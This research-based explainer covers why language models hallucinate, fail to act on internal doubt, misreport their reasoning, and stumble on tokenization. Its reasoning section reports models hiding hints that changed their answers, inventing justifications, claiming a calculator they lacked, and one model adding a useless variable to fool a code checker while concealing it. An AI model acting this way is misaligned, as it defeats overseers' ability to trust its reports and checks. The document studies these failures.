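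Moon's own tests suggest that smaller models may hardly use the threshold. They covered 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that restricted replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Moon also told the models how likely a given answer was to be correct, so that they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.04.

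Wording can have a large effect in bigger models too. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar test where Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction, and 13 of them produced abstention rates above 80% when the threshold was 100%. An open rubric makes a test fairer, but a developer can't assume that a model will follow the rule just because it is in the prompt.

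### Is some hallucination unavoidable?

The proof in Kalai and Vempala's 2023 paper, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", applies to models that write text without a prompt and are calibrated, meaning that they match the statistics of their training text. People do write sentences about what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday, so a model that predicts text well must give such sentences some probability. If it writes with those probabilities, it will produce sentences of this kind, and most will be false. Despite the paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, since later training can reduce it by making the model less calibrated.

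Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make the much more general argument that no training method or architecture can prevent every error. They number all the models on a list that a computer program could produce, which covers every existing language model, and all possible questions. They then define the right answer to the first question as something other than the first model's reply, the right answer to the second question as something other than the second model's reply, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. If the right answer to each question must also differ from the replies of all earlier models on the list, every model is wrong infinitely often.

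The proof is valid, but it defines the correct answers so that the models get them wrong, and real birthdays aren't determined that way. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but show that a model's error rate can still be made as low as one likes, even if it errs on infinitely many questions. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, but people almost never ask them. Their result requires enough good training data and excludes cases where users' questions differ from those in training, which is where many practical problems occur.

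Xu and colleagues also allow only one correct output for each question, so "I don't know" counts as an error. They acknowledge that a model could avoid hallucinating by never answering, and that their theorem doesn't apply to a system with access to outside knowledge.

OpenAI's reply builds on both points. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it answered only what they cover and said "I don't know" to everything else. The reply is consistent with OpenAI's own bound, as the example with 100 people shows. If the model declines to answer about the 20 people it never read about, its error rate is zero. But it then gives "I don't know" a high probability where the source always gave a date, so $\delta$ rises to 20% and the minimum error rate guaranteed by the bound falls to zero.

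So the proofs and the reply are compatible. Hallucination is unavoidable if the model has to match its training text or if "I don't know" counts as a mistake. If neither is true, a system can avoid it, though possibly by answering very little. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, agrees that abstaining isn't an error but argues that nobody wants a system that only repeats what it has memorized. A system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to work out 1 × 2, but any system that goes beyond its examples will sometimes be wrong.

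Under the penalty rule, a model that followed a threshold of 0.9 perfectly would still get almost 10% of its least certain answers wrong. Raising the threshold toward 1 would push that error rate toward zero, but the model would then decline many questions it would have answered correctly. OpenAI is right that a model free to abstain need not hallucinate, but for a general-purpose assistant this is mostly a theoretical possibility. A realistic aim is a low error rate on the questions the model answers, while it still answers enough of them for users to accept.

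### Which errors better incentives can remove

Better incentives can lead a model to admit ignorance instead of guessing if it has some usable sign of doubt. OpenAI cites several studies in which a model's internal activations, or the consistency of its answers to related questions, helped predict whether it was right. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) denies that models have such a sign. It argues that abstaining is just another pattern learned from text, so a model can't determine when it is appropriate. This seems too strong given those studies, and a learned pattern is good enough if it leads the model to abstain mostly when it would otherwise be wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that rewarding "I don't know" in training reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance.

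Incentives can't give a model facts it lacks. In the example with 100 people, they can at best lead the model to answer 80 questions correctly and abstain on the other 20. To answer those 20, the system needs a source of birthdays outside the weights, such as a database or a web search. A developer could instead train the model on the missing dates, but someone would have to collect them first, and there would always be other dates missing. An outside source can help even with facts that were in the training text. Kalai and Vempala consider it reasonable for a model to consult a database built entirely from that text, since its weights also have to store a lot of other information.

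Incentives also do little about errors like a treaty date that is wrong in every source. A model that is 99% sure of the wrong date will give it under any confidence threshold below 99%, and only a better source or better training data can correct the error.

Grading incentives still matter when a model can look things up. Searches often find nothing useful, and OpenAI points out that ordinary grading then still rewards guessing.

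## What models fail to report about their own uncertainty and reasoning

Researchers who look inside models have found the signs of doubt that better incentives rely on, but these signs often don't change the answer. Similarly, when users ask a model how it reached an answer, its explanation may leave out what produced that answer.

The fix depends on why a model misreports its uncertainty or reasoning. If the model can access the information but has learned to report something else, more training can change that. If the part of the model that holds the information isn't connected to the part that writes the report, developers may need to add a separate readout of the model's internal state.

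### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, which sport Michael Batkin plays. It apologized and said it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. When they gave it only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, it wrote "Pickleball". Pretraining had taught it to continue text plausibly, and fine-tuning had taught it to decline such questions in a chat.

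*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how a language model declines to answer questions. The researchers built a more readable approximation of the model out of features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a single concept, and checked their findings by strengthening or suppressing the same patterns in the real model. One group of features pushes the model toward saying that it can't answer. The chat format alone activates this group, so the model answers only when something suppresses it. The name Michael Jordan activates features for people and topics the model knows about, and these suppress the group. When the researchers artificially activated the same features for Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognize, the model named a sport, such as chess, instead of declining.

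A familiar name can trigger this mechanism even when the model lacks the fact in question. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several features for known people were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), these mistakes can occur when the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. This could also be why a chatbot invents a birthday for Adam Kalai, whose name is on many papers but whose birthday is probably on few web pages.

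The account is incomplete. The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they had to push features far beyond their normal levels to get clear effects. Activating the features for unfamiliar names also did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, although the simple version of the account predicts it would.

### Doubt that doesn't change the answer

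Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same choice in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model writes anything, it already has a score for every possible first token. The researchers listed the tokens that begin replies such as "I don't know" or "Insufficient evidence" and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. They then compared the best score in each group:

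$$\Delta = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of answering tokens and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of abstaining tokens. A positive margin $\Delta$ means the model leans toward answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so at a temperature of 1 its top answering token was about 26 times as probable as its top abstaining token. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the models went on to write.

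The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. Some questions in KUQ have no definite answer, some in SQuAD 2.0 have no answer in the accompanying passage, and some in MuSiQue need several documents, one of which is missing. To measure how well the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions, the researchers used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

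Suppose three answerable questions have margins of 5, 3 and 1, and three unanswerable ones have margins of 4, −1 and −2. If each answerable question is paired with each unanswerable one, the answerable question has the higher margin in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. A model that answers whenever the margin is positive will answer one of the three unanswerable questions. Adding 5 to every margin keeps the order and the AUROC the same, but the model then answers all six questions. A model's margins can therefore be good at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones even when the model never declines to answer.

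In the experiment, the AUROC was above chance for every model on every dataset, averaging 0.811 and ranging from 0.640 to 0.913. Yet the models leaned toward answering an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues split the margin into contributions from the model's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and its MLP layers, which process the information at each position. They gave each of these components an adjustable switch and trained the switches to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They also applied pressure to turn every switch on in one run and off in another. The components whose switches resisted this pressure made up the circuit, typically about 5% of the total. Components that pushed toward answering tended to act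 in earlier layers, while those that pushed toward abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the earlier push toward answering.

Strengthening the abstaining components was a poor remedy. Running them at up to three times their normal strength reduced the share of unanswerable questions the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised the share of answerable questions the models declined from 32.0% to 41.5%.

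A small neural network did better by using the contribution of each component in the circuit to estimate the probability that the question was answerable. The system abstained when this probability fell below a threshold. On held-out questions, it chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than with the model's own margin. A network that used randomly chosen components instead did about as well as the margin. HaMI, an existing detector that uses the model's full internal state, averaged about 79%, so a developer could get most of the benefit without finding the circuit first. On two datasets not used in training the network, the gain averaged 6.9 points across 12 models, including two larger ones with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

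Most of the improvement came from the models declining fewer answerable questions, with the share falling from 32.0% to 12.7%. If half of the questions were unanswerable, the accuracy figures imply that the share of unanswerable questions the models answered fell only from about 30% to 25%. Only this smaller drop removes false answers, so the 12.2-point improvement overstates the gain in honesty.

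These results may not carry over to the models most people use. The researchers tested only unanswerable questions, not answerable ones that a model gets wrong, such as Kalai's birthday. They also measured the margin before the first token, but many leading models write long reasoning before they answer and could change course as they do. Further training can also change how often a model abstains. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, one of its frontier models, abstained less often on factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. The 27% is therefore not an estimate for frontier models, but it shows that a model can fail to act on doubt that is already in its scores.

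### Describing a sum the schoolbook way

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. Inside the model, one set of features computed an approximate sum, near 92, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

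Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating training text in which people describe carrying the 1, while it learned to add by whatever internal method made its predictions more accurate. Nothing in this process required the explanation to match the method.

The reasoning a model writes while producing an answer can also be false. The researchers asked for the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation, but their method could have missed one. In another version, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model worked backward, dividing 4 by 5, and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine.

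### Leaving out a hint

Tracing a model's internal activity takes a lot of work, so most researchers test explanations from the outside. They ask the model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint about the answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, its reasoning should mention the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes such a test on two models that write out their reasoning before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

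Anthropic then rewarded a model for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The model learned to choose them in more than 99% of cases, but in most test settings its reasoning disclosed this less than 2% of the time. The reasoning often contained a made-up argument for the wrong answer instead.

Later results are more mixed. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and a judge model found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and the size of the model had little to do with it. The type of hint mattered more:

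| What the prompt claimed | Share of reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A metadata tag gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% |

(The table omits the sixth hint, which only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer.)

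R1 acknowledged the hint 74.8% of the time in this test, nearly twice the rate that Anthropic found. Young says the likely reasons are that the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. The choice of judge matters, since a second method of scoring the same cases put the overall rate at 82.6% instead of 69.7%. Some answers may also have switched by chance, as they can after any change to a prompt, and in those cases the hint had no influence for the model to report.

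Young also searched the text for words related to the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. A keyword search is a rough measure, but a gap this large means that users who see only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint, even when the model mentions it in its reasoning.

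Reasoning models do mention such cues significantly more often than models that don't reason first, according to *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). Written reasoning is also more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) supports this with tests of eleven models in which the hints gave the answer only after a calculation. Some newer models have largely stopped using planted hints, which makes the simple version of the test less useful.

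Models can misdescribe their reasoning even when the prompt contains no hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both questions about a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. For one question it compared their hemispheres, and for the other it argued that "south of" means little for places so far apart.

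Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean toward yes or no on similar questions. By this measure, the rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first. The researchers could partly predict the lean from the models' internal activity before the reasoning began, which suggests that the models sometimes construct an argument for an answer they already favor. But they acknowledge that the change in wording may instead have made the models recall different facts.

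Anthropic reported in 2026 that the written reasoning of its model Claude Opus 4.8 reflected the model's later behavior well. Such reasoning is useful for predicting what a model will do, but it can still leave out some of what caused the behavior.

### Detecting a planted concept

To check a model's self-report, a researcher needs to know the internal state it is supposed to describe. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) created a known state by injecting a concept into a model's internal activity. Lindsey recorded the activity when the model was about to discuss a certain word, subtracted its average activity for other words, and added the difference to its activity in another conversation. In that conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

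Lindsey set four criteria for genuine introspection:

- The report is accurate.
- It depends on the state it describes, so a different state would produce a different report.
- The model couldn't have worked it out by reading its own earlier output.
- The model registers the state internally before reporting it.

Lindsey had only indirect evidence for the last one. Injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread", but there is no obvious reason it should make the model answer yes when asked if it notices anything.

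At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. None of the released Claude models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting concepts also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward yes can't explain the result. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied any injected thought but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Even in successful trials, the model may have made up the rest of its description, such as how the thought felt.

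In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a reply by Opus 4.1 where it made no sense, then asked the model whether it had meant to write that. The model normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intentional if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into its internal activity before that reply. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as the text.

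An independent researcher repeated the detection test on Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, and got no successes in 400 trials. Weak injections had no visible effect, and strong ones made the model name the concept but write nonsense. This result counts against the idea that any large fine-tuned model will have the ability, but it doesn't prove that Llama lacks it, because the attempt covered only two concepts and used a compressed copy of the model.

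Other open models have shown part of the ability. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that two of the largest could detect that something was wrong but often misidentified the concept, most commonly as "apple". A test like Lindsey's, which requires the model to name the right concept, would count those trials as failures.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the detection of injected concepts in Google's Gemma 3 27B to a circuit similar to the one that made Claude decline questions about Michael Batkin. Some features push the model toward answering no by default, and signs of an injection suppress them. The researchers suspected that fine-tuning had taught the model to deny having thoughts, so they removed the internal pattern that makes it refuse requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. In a separate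 experiment, adding a single trained set of numbers to the model's internal activity raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points, with no false alarms.

The prompt can also bring out the ability to detect an injection. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that the open model Qwen-32B had an internal signal of the injection, but that the signal weakened in the last layers. Detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the model was given accurate information about how introspection might work. Much of the failure in these models seems to come from what they have learned to say.

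### Which reports training can correct

A learned tendency explains much of the failure on unanswerable questions. The doubt already reaches the scores for the first token. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a simpler program that only reweighted the circuit's contributions and added them up, and it gained 10.6 of the 12.2 points. Fine-tuning could plausibly make a similar adjustment inside the model. A developer who can't retrain the model could run the small program beside it and use the output as one of several possible confidence scores for deciding when to withhold an answer.

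Leaving out hints also seems to be mostly a tendency of models, since they often mention the hint in their reasoning and then omit it from the answer. Training can help, and *CRoS* (2026) gives examples of a model that names hints after training with a reward for reasoning that affects the answer. It is less clear that a model could report a general bias toward answering no, which may never appear in the text it writes.

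The addition example is the best candidate for a missing connection. The model's design doesn't rule out an accurate report, because attention heads can carry information from the position where the model did the sum to the position where it describes the calculation. But ordinary training does little to make the model use them this way.

Training can apparently build such connections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Rivera and Africa fine-tuned models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and to name 71.2% of concepts that were not in the training data. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) examines models fine-tuned to report an internal signal from earlier in the text, and identifies attention heads that link the signal's position to the report's.

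The researchers could grade each report in these experiments because they had planted or measured the internal state. Nobody knows in advance how a model will add two numbers, so to grade its reports, a developer would first need a tool that can read the method from the model's activity. Without one, training might only teach the model to give a more plausible explanation. It could learn to report that it estimates the sum and works out the last digit separately, which would be true for 36 + 59. But it might give the same explanation for a sum it had memorized, so the report would fail Lindsey's second criterion.

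A developer who had such a tool could also use it directly, without asking the model. The blogger akulakov describes a case from Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model added a useless variable to a program to fool an automatic checker. The model didn't mention this in its written reasoning, but a tool that turns the model's internal activity into words produced the phrase "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

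A readout of this kind can also be wrong, and it requires access to the model's internal activity, which outside users of closed models usually don't have. It can be slow too. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words.

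## Failures caused by the tokenizer and the output vocabulary

Much of the trouble in failures that seem to come from the tokenizer or the output vocabulary turns out to be in the model's weights, which fine-tuning can change. For example, when a model miscounts the letters in a word, the tokenizer is an obvious possible cause because it gives the model numbers instead of letters. A model asked for a seahorse emoji may print a fish, which seems to be a fault in the output vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens the model can write. Fine-tuning doesn't change the tokenizer or the vocabulary, because developers choose both before training begins.

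### How a word becomes tokens

Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes. This method builds the vocabulary from a large body of text, starting with single bytes (in English, one byte is one letter, digit or punctuation mark). It finds the most common pair of neighbors in the text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times.

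Suppose the text is only "cat cat car". The starting vocabulary is c (1), a (2), t (3) and r (4), ignoring the spaces. The most common pair is c and a, which occurs three times, so "ca" becomes token 5. The most common pair is now "ca" and t, so "cat" becomes token 6. If the process stops there, the tokenizer turns "cat" into 6 and "car" into 5, 4. Nothing about the number 6 shows that the word has three letters or that one of them is an a.

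A model can still learn how its tokens are spelled, because a token always stands for the same letters. *CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models recovered correct spellings. One suggested explanation is that related words split into tokens differently, as "cat" and "car" do here, which gives the model clues about each token's letters.

Unless a tokenizer discards information, two different words never produce the same tokens, so the right letter count can't change while the context stays the same. The argument from identical contexts therefore doesn't apply to letter counting, and training could in principle teach it. *Efficiency Measured in English* (Pramod, 2026) tested mBERT, an older multilingual model from Google that replaces words it can't represent with an "unknown" marker. This marker made up 87.9% of the tokens for text in Odia, an Indian script.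 No training could teach the model to tell apart the words replaced by the marker. Many other tokenizers keep the information by breaking an unfamiliar character into bytes.

### Counting letters and locating them

Uzan and Pinter's benchmark, CharBench, tests how accurately models answer questions about the letters in a word. It uses 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters and four kinds of question. The seven models tested date mostly from 2024, and none reasons before answering, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

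| Task | Example | Average accuracy | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | How often does "s" appear in "mississippi"? | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count the different letters | How many unique characters are in "balloon"? | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Find the first occurrence | Where is the first "e" in "cheese"? | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find the last occurrence | Where is the last "n" in "cinnamon"? | 32.4% | 63.1% |

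To see whether tokenization explained the errors, Uzan and Pinter measured how strongly various properties of a word correlated with a correct answer. When models counted one letter, the number of tokens in the word had an average correlation of only −0.05. Models tended to make more mistakes when the letter appeared more times (−0.31) or the word was longer (−0.21).

When the task was to locate a letter, the number of tokens again made almost no difference, but accuracy fell as the token containing the letter got longer. For GPT-4o, the correlation between token length and accuracy was −0.25 for the first occurrence and −0.26 for the last, stronger than for any other property measured. One plausible reason is that counting doesn't require the order of the letters. A model that has learned that "straw" contains one r and "berry" two only has to add them. Locating a letter requires the exact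 order inside the token, and a longer token has more positions to confuse.

These correlations are weak, however. A correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in whether answers are right, and longer tokens also tend to occur in longer words. Changing the tokenization while keeping the word the same is more informative.

Zheng and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, 1,001 letter-counting questions, first with the usual tokens and then with every character as a separate token. Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5%, so separating the characters removed about a fifth of the errors, but the model still miscounted more than a quarter of the time. It had never trained on text split this way, so a model that had might gain more.

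Arithmetic benefited much more. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000, 0. Grouping them from the right, as people do with commas, raised accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2% without changing the model's weights.

Newer models do better on well-known letter-counting questions. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the leading models of November 2025 correctly counted the r's in "strawberry", but slight variations could still cause errors. Gemini failed when the word had an extra r and the question included a distracting remark in parentheses. Made-up words also caused errors. The paper presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question, so a correct answer to it is weak evidence that a model can count letters in general. The evidence for the failures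 is a few screenshots from deliberate attempts to cause errors, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the screenshots don't give a current error rate. A developer could measure that rate by testing the model on invented words that can't have been in its training data.

### Counts that don't reach the answer

A model that miscounts visible letters may never have worked out the count, or it may have worked it out and then written something else. Several studies from 2026 support the second explanation, at least for small counts. They use probes, simple programs trained to read a quantity from a model's internal activity. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that probes on the middle and later layers of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, could read how many times most letters occurred in a word.

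Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven open models how many items were in a list of 3 to 15. When the models answered wrongly, probes still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Splitting the items into more tokens didn't make the task harder. Every model was more accurate on random strings than on common words, even though the strings used about four times as many tokens. (The strings were also easier to tell apart, which may have helped.)

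Qwen 2.5 32B got every ten-item list in one group right but only 5% of the eleven-item lists, often giving a nearby even number instead. Llama 3.1 70B tended to answer too low. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports another test in which the right answer, 10, was among a model's top five candidates in its late layers but ranked below 8.

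One proposed explanation is that the output layer can't read the count. To score token $i$, the output layer takes its row of numbers for that token, $w_i$, multiplies each by the matching number in the internal state $h$, and adds the results:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h$$

Suppose a model's internal state consists of two numbers, and the second is the count. If the output layer's rows for the digits all have a zero in second place, the digits get the same scores whether the count is 3 or 8, so the count has no effect on which digit the model outputs. *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, by Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues, reports this pattern in six models. Correcting the output layer by adjusting about 0.001% of the models' parameters improved single-digit counting by up to 80%.

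*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) also found that the internal directions encoding the count were almost perpendicular to the output layer's rows for digits. Garcia asked Qwen3-8B questions such as how many cats a passage mentioned, and retrained either the nine output rows for the digits 1 to 9 or part of the attention mechanism. The results of these repairs suggest that the output layer is only part of the problem.

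| What Garcia retrained | Accuracy when choosing among nine digits | Accuracy when writing freely |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Nine rows of the output layer | 60.7% | 0% |
| Part of the attention mechanism | 96.0% | 83.1% |

With the repaired rows, the model also gave the right digit 60.3% of the time when it had to pick a single next token from its whole vocabulary, up from zero, but the gain disappeared when it wrote freely. Garcia concludes that the model also fails to pass the count along properly. The probes read the count at the positions where the passage mentioned the animals, while the output layer reads only the last position in the prompt. Attention has to move the count to that last position, which would explain why retraining attention worked so much better.

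The near-perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model's internal state has 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large are nearly always close to perpendicular. The exact scores also depend heavily on the setup. With other prompt formats and reply lengths, the unmodified model's accuracy when writing freely ranged from 0.1% to 38.8%.

A fix that works in one model may fail in another that makes the same mistake. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of one late MLP layer. This corrected 20% to 25% of the odd-length errors in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which also tends to turn odd counts into even ones. Even in Qwen, the change corrected 84 answers in one test but made 182 correct answers wrong.

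Better readouts also have limits. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that once a list exceeds a model's counting capacity, no part of the model that the researchers examined holds the exact count, and their readouts were right at most 11% of the time. The model therefore needs another way to count long lists.

### Phantom edits

Tokenization can also complicate editing, because different token sequences can spell the same word. With the small vocabulary above, a model could write "cat" as [6], [5, 3] or [1, 2, 3]. The tokenizer always produces the first, but a model may write any of them, and the user sees the same word each time.

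*Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) asked eleven open models to replace only the bracketed words in news articles. In more than 11,000 attempts, the models sometimes replaced the word, sometimes repeated it with the same tokens, and sometimes wrote the same word with different tokens, which the paper calls a phantom edit. For example, a model might replace the single token "unbelievable" with "un", "bel" and "ievable". Phantom edits occurred in models of all sizes, and larger models did not always make more real replacements.

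The researchers say that the model "believes" it has replaced the word because the token numbers have changed. But they only compared the input and output tokens. They didn't examine the models' internal activity or ask the models whether the word had changed. The results are equally consistent with a model that copied the word instead of replacing it.

The brackets may have turned some ordinary copies into phantom edits. Many vocabularies have two tokens for a common word, one with the preceding space and one without. A word right after an opening bracket has no space before it, so a model that copied the word but dropped the brackets would often have to switch to the token with the space. In Gemma 3 4B, 72% of phantom edits replaced a single token with another single token, and the researchers attribute most of these to such pairs.

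This can't explain why "unbelievable" would come out in three pieces, but the researchers' use of sampling might. Sampling would occasionally make the models start a word with an unlikely piece such as "un". With that piece in the context, they would naturally go on to finish the familiar word.

Ayoobi and colleagues also stopped the models from using the tokens involved in phantom edits. These edits fell to between 0% and 5% of attempts, and the models made more real replacements, so they could often find another word. But this isn't evidence of what the models had believed, since a model that can't write the original word has to write something else.

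Zheng and colleagues' results also make the claim about belief less likely. They gave three instruction-tuned models 20 benchmarks with the questions split into tokens at random. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. When every character was a separate token, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%, respectively. Models that treated each new split as a different word would have done far worse.

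However, the different ways of splitting a word are not fully interchangeable. Zheng and colleagues found evidence that models treat unusual splits as misspellings. Models that had only been pretrained imitated the supposed mistakes, with replies such as "I aam glade tio hear". Fine-tuning on examples of instructions and replies removed most of this problem, even though the examples used only normal tokens. Training can therefore make a model much less sensitive to how the tokenizer splits its input.

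A few tokens change how a model interprets a word. When researchers asked text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model, about "TheNitrome", it described curry. When they added a space ("The Nitrome"), it gave a sensible answer about a game developer. Such tokens can arise when a string is common enough to enter the vocabulary but too rare in the model's own training text for the model to learn its meaning.

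Users care whether the word changed, so a model's report that it replaced every marked word is false if any of them is unchanged, whichever tokens the model used. Software can catch this by comparing the text before and after the edit, without looking at tokens.

### The seahorse emoji

No seahorse emoji exists, but in 2025 many people noticed that chatbots insisted there was one and then failed to produce it. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes ChatGPT trying horses, unicorns and sea animals one after another before suggesting a combination of emojis instead.

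Theia Vogel investigated why models think a seahorse emoji exists and offers two explanations, quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*. Many people wrongly remember one, so the training text may contain their claims. Or the model may have generalized from the many sea animals that do have emojis, as a person might. A seahorse emoji was formally proposed, but the proposal was rejected in 2018.

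The false belief that a seahorse emoji exists leads to a strange output because of how the output layer chooses a token. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes Brian Huang's explanation that, to write an emoji, the model has to build an internal state that resembles the output layer's row for that emoji. For a seahorse, it builds something like "seahorse" plus "emoji", but no row matches that state.

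Suppose the internal state consists of three numbers, for how strongly it represents an emoji, a sea animal and a horse. For a seahorse emoji it might be (2, 1, 1). The output layer's rows for some real emojis, and for the missing one, would give these scores:

| Emoji | Row | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | (1, 1, 0) | 3 |
| Horse | (1, 0, 1) | 3 |
| Car | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| Seahorse, if it existed | (1, 1, 1) | 4 |

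A seahorse emoji would score highest if the output vocabulary had one, but it doesn't, so the model prints a fish or a horse. Real internal states have thousands of numbers, and some emojis take several tokens, but the principle is the same. Once the wrong emoji is in the context, the model can recognize that it isn't a seahorse, so it may apologize and try again, with the same result.

The first of two separate failures is the false belief, which is in the weights. Training can correct it, and so can information in the prompt. heise found that Gemini and Meta AI already identified the emoji as a false memory. Gemini mentioned discussions of it on TikTok and Reddit, so it may have learned this from newer training text or a web search, neither of which requires a change to the output layer. With the right belief, the model would say that there is no such emoji and would not try to print one.

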